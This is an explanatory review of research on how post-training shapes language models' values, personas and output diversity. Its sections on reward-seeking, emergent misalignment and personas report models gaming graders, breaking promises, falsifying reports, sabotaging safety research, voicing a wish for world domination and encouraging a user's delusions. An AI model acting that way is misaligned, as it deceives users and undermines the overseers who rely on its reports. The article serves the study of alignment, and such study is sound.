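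They also tested whether the training would affect behaviour on topics it didn't cover. In one run, the 5% contained only conversations about health. The model did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, most of which had nothing to do with health. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. On a general test of misalignment it gained 3.7 points, which could easily be chance. In another run, they left health and science out of the 5%, and the model still improved on health evaluations.

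### Checking what caused the improvement

The added conversations might have improved the model whatever the reward was. To check, Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations, while the model with the original reward improved on seven. In the similar Gemini experiment on teachers, Google DeepMind also kept the prompts fixed but changed the answers instead of the reward, and the model's behaviour changed there too.

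The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at questions that both models answered, so more frequent refusals alone probably don't explain its gains. It refused in 23.9% of responses on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In ordinary chat, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

The model might also have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. Sixteen of the evaluations used data from real users, which should look less like a test. The trained model did better on 14 of these, but the mean gain was only 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 for the whole set. Test recognition could explain part of this difference, though the sixteen may also have measured behaviours that are harder to improve.

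### Resistance to harmful steering

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to make the trained model behave badly, first by adding a prompt that asked for careless and misleading medical advice. This lowered the baseline's average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336, so the trained model lost about half as much. A prompt that asked for careful advice helped both models equally, so the training had not made the model ignore prompts in general.

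In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice. Earlier research had found that such fine-tuning can make a model misbehave in unrelated areas too. On three evaluations of general alignment, the comparison model's score fell by an average of 0.36 and the trained model's by 0.10. Both models became much worse on health, where the fine-tuning directly taught bad answers.

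This second result is weaker evidence that rewarding good traits helps, because the comparison model had no reinforcement learning. As Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, any long run of reinforcement learning might make a model's existing behaviour harder to change. The first test doesn't have this problem, because its baseline had the same amount of reinforcement learning.

### The open replication

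OpenAI did not release its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own version with open models in *Beneficial Trait RL*. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, for 100 steps of GRPO. The model generated 16 answers to each of 32 prompts per step, or 51,200 answers in total. The run was tiny compared with those behind commercial models.

The main results held up. GPT-OSS-20B improved on the beneficial traits in subject areas left out of training, did better on separate alignment benchmarks and became harder to steer with harmful persona prompts. But the effects were much weaker when Samyani and Jozdien tried the same method on Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small.

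They suggest that their synthetic conversations may not have been good enough to teach these models anything, or that newer models may have less room to improve. The second explanation would fit with how GRPO works, since a model learns nothing from a prompt if all 16 of its answers are already equally truthful. Conversations hard enough that these models often fail would help test this.

So far, the clear successes have all been with OpenAI's models. That may be a coincidence, but it is a good reason not to assume that 5% of such data would have the same effect on Gemini.

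### Rewards that change values by accident

Reinforcement learning may also change a model's values unintentionally. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from a training run that OpenAI used to improve its o3 model's abilities, without any safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what its grader rewards, even against the wishes of its users and developers.

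Researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the grader's preferences don't influence the model's behaviour, the first copy should be no more likely than the second to break the promise.

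| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the end of the run, the model's honesty depended largely on what it predicted the grader would reward. The developers had not set out to train this. But predicting the grader's response presumably helps a model score well on many tasks, so training can reinforce it like other traits that happen to go with high reward.

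In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The o3 and Olmo 3 training runs probably differ in length, tasks and model size, so this doesn't refute the o3 result. It does mean that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't always make a model care more about its grader.

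### When the reward depends on values

The Gemini and OpenAI results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments tested different things. Google DeepMind tested what reinforcement learning did in one company's pipeline by leaving out whatever reinforcement learning Google normally uses, and the scores hardly changed. OpenAI added a reward designed to change the scores, and they changed, which shows what reinforcement learning can do.

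One likely difference is whether answers that express a value score higher, which the Price equation requires for selection by reward to strengthen that value. In UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, an answer's stance had little to do with whether it was preferred, and the models' stances mostly changed less than they had during training on WildChat. OpenAI's reward for general helpfulness did not depend enough on truthfulness or caution to improve them, while its reward for beneficial traits did.

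A reward that depends on a value can also have little effect if the model already expresses that value in nearly all its answers. If the SFT-only version of Gemini already refuses a harmful request in 99% of its answers, even a perfect reward for refusing could raise the rate by only one percentage point. The close match between the SFT-only and production models might mean that Google's rewards did not depend on safety, or that SFT had left little to improve. Training a deliberately less safe version of Gemini with the same rewards would show which explanation is right.

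SFT and reinforcement learning still differ in how convenient they are for setting values. With SFT, a developer needs only answers that show the desired conduct, and 734 examples were enough to remove date confusion. Reinforcement learning requires a reward that reliably detects the conduct and a model that already shows it some of the time, but it doesn't require a teacher that already behaves well.

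### Reinforcement learning hidden in the SFT data

A trait that a model learns in SFT may have originated in reinforcement learning, because the SFT answers may come from a teacher model that learned the trait that way. Learning from a teacher model is common. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) notes that Google's open model Gemma 3 learned from a larger teacher that was already a finished chat model. It also says that DeepSeek used SFT to train small Qwen and Llama models on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

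DeepSeek-R1 learned much of its way of reasoning through reinforcement learning, but the smaller models distilled from it were trained only with SFT. Someone comparing one of these smaller models before and after each training stage would attribute everything it learned from R1 to SFT, including habits that R1 had acquired through reinforcement learning.

The same problem affects *Value Drifts*. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat makes models neutral because GPT-3.5 tends to give neutral answers that resemble refusals. OpenAI used RLHF to train both GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-003, the model that wrote Alpaca's answers. So SFT in these experiments may have passed on values that earlier raters had rewarded, much as SFT data may have passed ChatGPT's goblins from one model to the next. GPT-3.5 may instead have been neutral before its RLHF, because the people who wrote its SFT answers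 were careful about politics. We can't distinguish these explanations by looking at the behaviour of models trained on its answers.

Gemini's SFT data could hide earlier reinforcement learning in the same way. The Google DeepMind team points out that a behaviour is easier to transfer to later models once a teacher has it, for example through reinforcement learning. The team could measure how much this matters with its method of swapping answers. It could have a production Gemini model and a version of that model from before reinforcement learning answer the same SFT prompts, then train a separate copy of the same base model on each set of answers. If a trait appeared only with the production model's answers, it would have come from that model's reinforcement learning, even though the student learned it through SFT.

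## Does post-training create the assistant's character or choose one learned earlier?

At least in the models researchers have examined, post-training mostly selects and refines a character that the model learned to imitate in pretraining. Training on new documents can change which characters are available. Reinforcement learning may also create dispositions that don't belong to any character, but the evidence for that is harder to interpret.

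### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic claim that a model learns in pretraining to simulate personas, meaning the people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text, because predicting what someone will say next requires some idea of what they know and want. They also claim that post-training refines one of these personas, the Assistant, which then answers users. They credit earlier writers with the general idea.

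In one of their examples, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 finishes a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. The model writes that David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. The model could therefore invent a character with a hidden motive before it had any chat training.

The persona selection model is broader than the claim that RLHF selects among outputs, which concerns whether a feasible number of samples would have included a given answer. It also covers the characters who would give those answers, and it applies to SFT as well as RLHF. For example, the base model would almost never write the contractor's two sentences about the moon landing, so SFT on them injects an answer. But the base model could easily write a character who explains things simply to children, so the same training also selects a character.

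A toy model makes this more precise. Suppose that each character $c$ has a weight $w_c$, and the model's answers are a mixture of what the characters would say:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_c w_c\, \pi_c(y \mid x).$$

Suppose also that training can change only the weights, each of which has its own logit. SFT on an answer $y$ then pushes the logit of character $c$ by

$$P(c \mid x, y) - w_c, \qquad \text{where } P(c \mid x,y) = \frac{w_c\, \pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

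is the probability that $c$ was the one who gave the answer. Reinforcement learning pushes it by $w_c(\bar r_c - \bar r)$ on average, where $\bar r_c$ is the character's average reward and $\bar r$ is the average for the whole mixture.

Both methods select among characters here, and neither can add one whose weight is zero. As with rare answers, SFT on an answer typical of a rare character can promote that character much faster than reinforcement learning can.

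The second formula also shows how raters can choose a character unintentionally. They compare individual answers, but training favours the character whose answers score best on average. If a charming flatterer scores higher than an honest adviser, training increases the flatterer's weight.

A real network doesn't store characters as separate entries, and training can change what a character says as well as how often it appears. Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that fine-tuning only reweights what the base model would predict.

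### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for the theory comes from Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw but doesn't mention it. They asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that called for AI to enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

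In a control experiment, the assistant's code was just as insecure, but the users had asked for insecure code, for example for a computer security class. The model trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned.

Marks and colleagues explain both results by considering what kind of person would give the training answers. Someone who slips flaws into a customer's code is probably malicious or careless, so training on those answers makes the Assistant more like such a person, but someone who writes insecure code on request is only following instructions. Developers now use this in inoculation prompting, where they change the training prompt to ask for the unwanted behaviour, which makes the behaviour less likely to spread.

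If fine-tuning worked exactly like Bayesian updating, it would need very few examples. The table shows this for three invented characters.

| Character | Starting weight | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | Weight after one example | Weight after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful programmer | 98.9% | 0.1% | 34% | 0.1% |
| Careless programmer | 1% | 10% | 35% | 11% |
| Saboteur | 0.1% | 90% | 31% | 89% |

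If the user asks for insecure code, all three characters might supply it 90% of the time. The example is then no evidence of which one wrote it, so the weights stay the same.

But after 6,000 examples, the saboteur's weight in this calculation would be almost exactly 100%, while GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only about a fifth of the time. One possible reason is that training also taught the ordinary Assistant to write insecure code. Once the Assistant did so reliably, further examples would no longer increase the saboteur's weight. Another is that the character who best fits the examples hides its malice in most conversations. Either way, the model had learned something more complicated than a switch from one existing character to another.

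Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, describes how training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Explicitly asking Claude to cheat during training prevented this. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute report some of the same effect outside a company's production training.

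In another experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to say that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. Someone living at that time would do both, and neither behaviour is malicious. This makes the result harder to explain without characters than emergent misalignment is. Training on one kind of bad answer might cause emergent misalignment by strengthening a general tendency towards bad answers.

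Marks and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues (2025), who used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. The most influential feature also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Artificially raising or lowering its activity made the model more or less misaligned. So fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a representation that the model already used for such characters.

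### Human habits in the Assistant

Some of the Assistant's odder behaviour also seems to come from pretraining. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refers to "our ancestors" and "our biology". OpenAI's o3 has claimed to run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

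Developers probably didn't reward any of these claims. However, the claims are weaker evidence than emergent misalignment, because a model could pick up phrases such as "our ancestors" from human writing without simulating a consistent person.

In another case, Anthropic researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which said it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in stories and essays about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal. The model more likely produced something a fictional AI would say, although the researchers' opening had already said that it had a secret goal.

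### The Assistant Axis

If post-training chooses an existing character, the base model should already have internal representations that resemble the Assistant's. In a project that Anthropic has summarised, researchers looked for such representations in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 characters, including an editor and a ghost, and recorded its average internal activity for each.

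They then compared the activity for the Assistant with the average for the other characters, and called the direction of the difference the Assistant Axis. It closely matched the direction along which the characters varied most. Evaluators, consultants and analysts were near the Assistant's end, while ghosts and hermits were at the other end.

The base versions the team examined had a very similar axis, associated with human roles such as therapist, consultant and coach. Post-training therefore did not create the distinction between Assistant-like characters and others.

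Shifting a model's activity along the axis also changes its behaviour. Pushing it away from the Assistant's end made the model more willing to take on other identities, and some models invented human names and careers for themselves. Pushing it towards the Assistant's end made the model harder to talk into playing a harmful character. A gentler method intervenes only when the activity leaves its normal range. It roughly halved the rate of harmful responses to a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, without reducing performance on capability tests.

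Even without a jailbreak, a model can drift away from the Assistant. In simulated conversations, coding questions kept the models near it, but therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI moved them away. In one such conversation, Qwen began to encourage a user's delusions as it drifted. Limiting its activity along the axis prevented this. Post-training had made the Assistant the default character, but other characters remained available.

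These results don't show that the base model already contained the finished Assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, the Assistant sits at an extreme end of the axis. Pretraining could have provided the axis, and post-training could have moved the Assistant along it beyond where any ordinary consultant or therapist sits. Whether that counts as choosing a character or creating one depends partly on how those terms are defined.

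Chat models also have some features that their base models lack. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, these made up less than 1% of features. Such features often relate to refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions. Even a small number of new features could matter a great deal. Marks and colleagues also note that current tools may be better at finding features that come from pretraining, which would make the theory look stronger than it is.

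### Adding characters through documents

In the toy model, neither SFT nor reinforcement learning can promote a character the model hasn't already learned. Continued pretraining on documents about such a character can add it. Marks and colleagues recommend this for traits that are rare in fiction, such as an AI being comfortable with people turning it off.

The documents can describe the character without showing it in action. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

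In a similar experiment, Anthropic trained pretrained models for three passes on one of two sets of documents about Claude. One set, of 149.9 million tokens, described Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating. The other, of 92.3 million tokens, described the opposite. Training on discussion of Claude's conduct could change how much a model cheated, even without demonstrations of that conduct. The strengths of the two effects are not directly comparable because the first set was larger, as the researchers had added extra facts to it.

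In the largest test so far, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared 6.9-billion-parameter models whose pretraining data contained different material about AI. They used language models to write millions of documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, about AI systems facing dangerous choices. In one version the AI behaved well, and in the other badly. Each version made up about 1% of one model's training data. For a third model, they filtered out most text about AI.

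The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an AI assistant one aligned and one misaligned action. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions but not those in the other 1,503. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Training data | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
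| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Training on documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to situations the documents didn't cover. The evidence that documents about misaligned AI make models worse is weaker. The model trained on them scored close to the 50% expected from random guessing, so it had almost no preference, and its results did not change in situations the documents didn't cover.

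The test also can't show whether a model has acquired a character that would behave well in practice. There were about 2,800 documents for each covered situation, so the model had many chances to learn which kind of action an AI in a story chooses. It might then recognise the better option on a test but act differently when given real tools.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same SFT and DPO. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with ordinary pretraining data still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on documents about aligned AI, so post-training had not erased the difference. The 2.15 million SFT conversations included about 150,000 safety examples, but these mostly concerned misuse by people rather than deception or power-seeking by AI.

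Unexpectedly, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI chose misaligned actions less often after post-training than the model trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, adding a bad character to the pretraining data doesn't always make post-training more likely to choose it.

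Adding the documents only during midtraining, the last 10% of base training, gave most of the benefit, so developers can change an existing base model instead of training a new one. Average performance on seven capability tests fell by at most four percentage points.

### A preference for what the grader rewards

Reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed behaviour in a network that has no characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues cite networks that started from random weights and learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, with no human games to imitate. They expect post-training to reuse characters when it can, because a language model already has them and they suit the conversational tasks that developers train on. That reasoning becomes weaker as developers use more reinforcement learning and apply it to less conversational tasks.

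Apollo Research and OpenAI studied OpenAI's o3 for one possible result of this training, reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), gives an example. A user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray note saying that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

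Such examples don't provide a reliable measure, because a model may recognise a note like this as a test. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each checkpoint on opposing documents, as in the promise-keeping test, but this time the documents were about coding style. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy uses style $f$, the measure is

$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users don't}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader doesn't}).$$

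A positive value means the model follows the grader's preferences. The documents described only what each side wanted, never what AI models did, so the model couldn't imitate an AI in the documents. They always included two sides with opposite preferences because, in early tests with only one side, models acted as if other parties agreed with it. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership would adopt a style after reading that European law required it.

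The team repeated this for four checkpoints of the o3 run, three coding styles and every pair from four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. As reinforcement learning went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against each of the others, though the increase was clear on some coding tests and uncertain on others. Its choices between the other three changed much less.

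The effect on honesty seen in the promise-keeping test also appeared in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports. Its behaviour again depended much more on the grader at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

This change would have been harder to see in the model's written reasoning. In separate tests, both checkpoints produced text about their graders in 30% to 32% of cases.

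Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose preferences they had set through SFT. It usually identified the right authority, but on three of four tests it failed to show that a model trained to please users preferred users to the grader. They also tested two models that researchers at Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. After that training, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

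### Is a reward-seeker a character?

These results show that reinforcement learning can change what governs a model's behaviour, but they don't show that the new behaviour comes from something other than the Assistant character. Pretraining text includes many students who write what the examiner wants and employees who work to a target, so the late checkpoint may be playing an assistant of that kind. Højmark and colleagues measure whether behaviour depends on beliefs about a grader. This can't distinguish such a character from a goal with no character behind it, because behaviour would depend on those beliefs in both cases.

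The effect also doesn't appear in every model, since vigji did not find it in Olmo 3. That is one replication by one person, but vigji published the code, training documents and outputs, so others can check whether the method worked as intended.

Reinforcement learning did change a related behaviour in the Olmo 3 family. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* measured how often the model's outputs mention that it may be in a test. The rate was about 1% during pretraining, rose during SFT, fell sharply during DPO and rose again during reinforcement learning. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled it. This doesn't contradict vigji's result, because a model can detect a test without aiming to satisfy the grader.

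The reasoning that models write before they answer might provide stronger evidence of something beyond a character. After a lot of reinforcement learning, this reasoning can contain strange or apparently meaningless language. Koller (2026) proves in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that RLVR permits unlimited drift of this kind and SFT does not. In Koller's experiments, drift appeared specifically on new reasoning tasks, where the rewarded behaviour could not be elicited from the base model.

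No person in the pretraining text would write such language, so it's hard to see which character the model could be imitating. But a model might use its reasoning as scratch paper and still give its final answers as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues say it's unclear whether their theory predicts readable reasoning, because they don't know whether models treat reasoning as something the Assistant thinks or as a separate computation.

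### What would count against the theory

Marks and colleagues are confident that characters explain an important part of an assistant's behaviour but leave open whether they explain all of it. The possibilities range from an underlying model that has its own goals and plays the Assistant to achieve them, to one that has no goals and only simulates characters who do. In between, post-training might produce a simple mechanism that chooses between characters and could have an effect that none of them intends.

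Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a character who knows and lies. Or it might usually play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, but switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system as a whole deceives the user, even though Bob answers truthfully and Alice is never asked.

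They also don't know whether the theory will remain useful as post-training grows. Their impression is that it predicted behaviour at least as well as before during 2025, when post-training expanded substantially, but they give no measurements.

The theory is difficult to refute because it allows for mistakes. When a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry", Marks and colleagues attribute the error to the underlying model's limited ability, much as an author who thinks water boils at 50°C will write characters who think so too. A convincing counterexample would therefore have to involve competent behaviour, such as a model pursuing the same unusual goal while playing many unrelated characters who have no reason to share it.

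One of their own experiments comes close to testing this. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which the user flips a coin to decide what to ask for, with heads meaning a dice problem and tails meaning help poisoning a city's water. Although the model was predicting the user's words rather than answering as the Assistant, it gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave the two results similar probabilities.

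The Assistant's preferences may have leaked into the user's part of the text, or the underlying model may have acquired preferences of its own. A useful next step would be to repeat the test in a story whose narrator wants the coin to land tails. If the model still predicted heads, the preference would not belong to the character it was writing, but it could still have leaked from the Assistant. The clearest evidence against the theory would be a preference that neither the character nor the Assistant has and that only the training reward can explain.

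## What does each route take away from a model?

Post-training often makes a model's answers less varied and its confidence less reliable, and it can make the model forget how to do things it used to do well. RLHF tends to cause the first two problems because it rewards a model for giving its best answer every time. SFT can cause all three, depending on who wrote the example answers. The main risk of continued pretraining is forgetting, which developers limit by mixing old training data with the new.

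### Why rewards narrow a model's answers

SFT and RLHF differ in how they treat people's disagreement about the best answer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) describes a hypothetical survey about the best way to reduce income inequality. A higher minimum wage gets 55% of the votes, education and job training 20%, a universal basic income 15%, and lower taxes on the wealthy 10%. If a developer used written answers from these people for SFT, the loss would be lowest when the model gave each answer as often as they did.

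Now suppose the developer asks the same people to compare answers in pairs, and the reward model learns their choices perfectly. If answer $i$ has a share $s_i$ of the votes and beats answer $j$ with probability $s_i/(s_i+s_j)$, its Bradley–Terry reward is $\log s_i$. Starting from a model that gives all four answers equally often, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(i) = \frac{s_i^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j s_j^{1/\beta}}.$$

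At $\beta = 1$ this reproduces the survey. The model recommends a higher minimum wage 81% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$ and 99% of the time at $\beta = 0.2$. With no KL penalty it would always recommend one. This happens even though the reward model is correct, because maximising an average score favours the highest-scoring answer, and scoring each answer separately gives no credit for variety.

Raters can add to the problem by preferring familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators favour answers that a base model finds likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Suppose this adds $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ to an answer's true quality $q(y)$. The optimal policy is then

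$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{q(y)/\beta}.$$

If a model uses two equally good story openings 80% and 20% of the time, setting $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ raises the share of the more common one to 94%. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises it above 99.9%. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because the reward model would only learn the same preference more precisely.

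### Variety after SFT and after RLHF

In an early comparison, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF using PPO. Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. A third measure, which counts how often sentences contradict or imply one another, showed no real difference.

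Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. Picking the best of 16 SFT summaries with the same reward model did not have this effect on wording or meaning, so the reward model alone can't explain the increased similarity.

In return, RLHF gave better results. GPT-4, as the judge, rated its summaries above the SFT model's on both Reddit posts and news articles, although neither model had trained on news articles. In a separate instruction-following test, RLHF's advantage held up best on the least familiar prompts, which contained several steps that built on each other. A developer who wants one good answer to an unusual request would probably accept this trade, but one who wants twenty story ideas might not.

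Kirk and colleagues tried to recover the lost variety with a stronger KL penalty. This lowered quality, as expected, but also lowered variety further. Under the tilting formula, a heavy enough penalty returns the policy to the SFT model, so these runs probably ended far from their optimum. Their usual setting of $\beta = 0.05$ also suggests this, because at the optimum one extra point of reward would multiply an answer's odds by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, leaving almost no variety to measure.

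The evidence comes mainly from tests on short summaries. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in variety between their instruction-following models, and suspected that their measures did not suit longer answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that narrowing isn't inevitable, since some models produce more varied text than the human writing they should resemble.

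### Which stage narrows newer models

Later studies traced the loss to different stages, including SFT, DPO and the reward step. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) explain part of the disagreement in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* by comparing the checkpoints that Olmo 3's developers released after every stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

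| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | | | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same three stages but trained on different data. Think's SFT answers came from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and SFT removed most of its variety. Instruct's SFT answers came from a wider range of sources, and DPO removed much more. Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint and recovered a median of 40% of the variety that checkpoint had lost. So SFT can restore variety when its data are broad enough, though retraining a collapsed model on anything new may account for some of the gain. The two datasets also differ in ways other than the number of teachers.

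The reinforcement learning in this table was RLVR without a KL penalty, so its lack of apparent harm doesn't show that RLHF is harmless. On grade-school maths, though, Instruct lost 37% of the base model's variety in the reinforcement learning stage, probably because one standard method solves most of these problems. The GRPO-trained model that Zhang and colleagues studied also gave less varied answers than its base model. Its 16 answers to a competition problem had an average of 3.2 different openings, compared with 15.6 for the base model. This kind of narrowing helps explain why base models catch up at large $k$ in pass@k tests.

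Some of the lost variety is harmless, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also makes fewer kinds of mistake. When Karouzos and colleagues remeasured variety among correct answers only, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained on one set of programming problems, compared with 57% to 64% on maths and 83% on following precise instructions.

The loss of variety is clearest in fiction. Sixteen stories by the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones, and sixteen by the finished models about 2.6. The finished models' stories were more alike even though they used a wider vocabulary. A judge model still preferred them to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but a judge that reads only one story from each model can't detect repetition across a model's stories.

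Such habits can come directly from training examples. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's recurring stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

### The mistake about text-davinci-002

In 2022, many people blamed RLHF for the narrow outputs of text-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3 that OpenAI had not trained with RLHF. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, by the pseudonymous researcher janus, described the model's strange behaviour. When asked "are bugs real?", it nearly always replied that there was no one answer, and it often gave each next token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97, while an older base model only slightly favoured 42.

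The model's usual answer was hard to change. When janus replaced part of an answer about bugs, the model often still ended with the same sentence. Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often, had little effect at first. At higher temperatures, the answers stayed close to the usual one until they became nonsense.

Janus originally said in the post's title that this was "due to RLHF", but corrected it in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* after learning that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI then published the method it had used, SFT on human demonstrations and on model-written answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was the first model in the series trained with RLHF, as Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains.

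*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* then tested that successor and found that it did not share the fixation on 97. On some prompts, its next token was even less predictable than the base model's. A commenter objected that text-davinci-003 wrote far more uniform poetry than text-davinci-002, and that next-token measurements can miss this. OpenAI once overtrained a model on a reward for positive sentiment, and its text ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. The model's next tokens might still have been hard to predict along the way.

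The correction did not fully rule out RLHF as the cause. An OpenAI researcher said that the highly rated answers came from "a mix of previously trained models", and nobody outside the company knows whether RLHF had shaped those models. If it had, SFT may have copied a habit that an earlier model learned through RLHF. The RLHF model text-davinci-003 lacked the fixation, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation, since a different RLHF model could have had it.

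Even without that history, training on answers rated 7 out of 7 is a form of rejection sampling, so human ratings determined much of what the model learned. To find out where a trait came from, researchers need checkpoints from before and after a training stage and need to know who or what wrote the data for that stage. Olmo 3 comes with both, but OpenAI provided neither for its 2022 models.

The broader observation still has support despite the mistake. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites work by West and Potts, who found that base models are better than their aligned versions at generating random numbers and playing games that reward unpredictability.

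### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Researchers usually group answers by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

Pretraining encourages good calibration. If a token comes next with probability $p$ and the model gives it probability $q$, the expected loss is $-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$, which is lowest when $q = p$, so overconfidence increases the loss.

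A reward for correct answers has no such effect. Suppose a model faces many two-option questions where option A is right 70% of the time, and it can't tell which questions are the exceptions. If a correct answer earns 1 point, A earns 0.7 on average and B earns 0.3. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of choosing A by $e^{0.4/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a well-calibrated model that starts by choosing A 70% of the time ends up choosing it 99% of the time. Always choosing A maximises the average score, but the model's probabilities no longer show how likely it is to be right.

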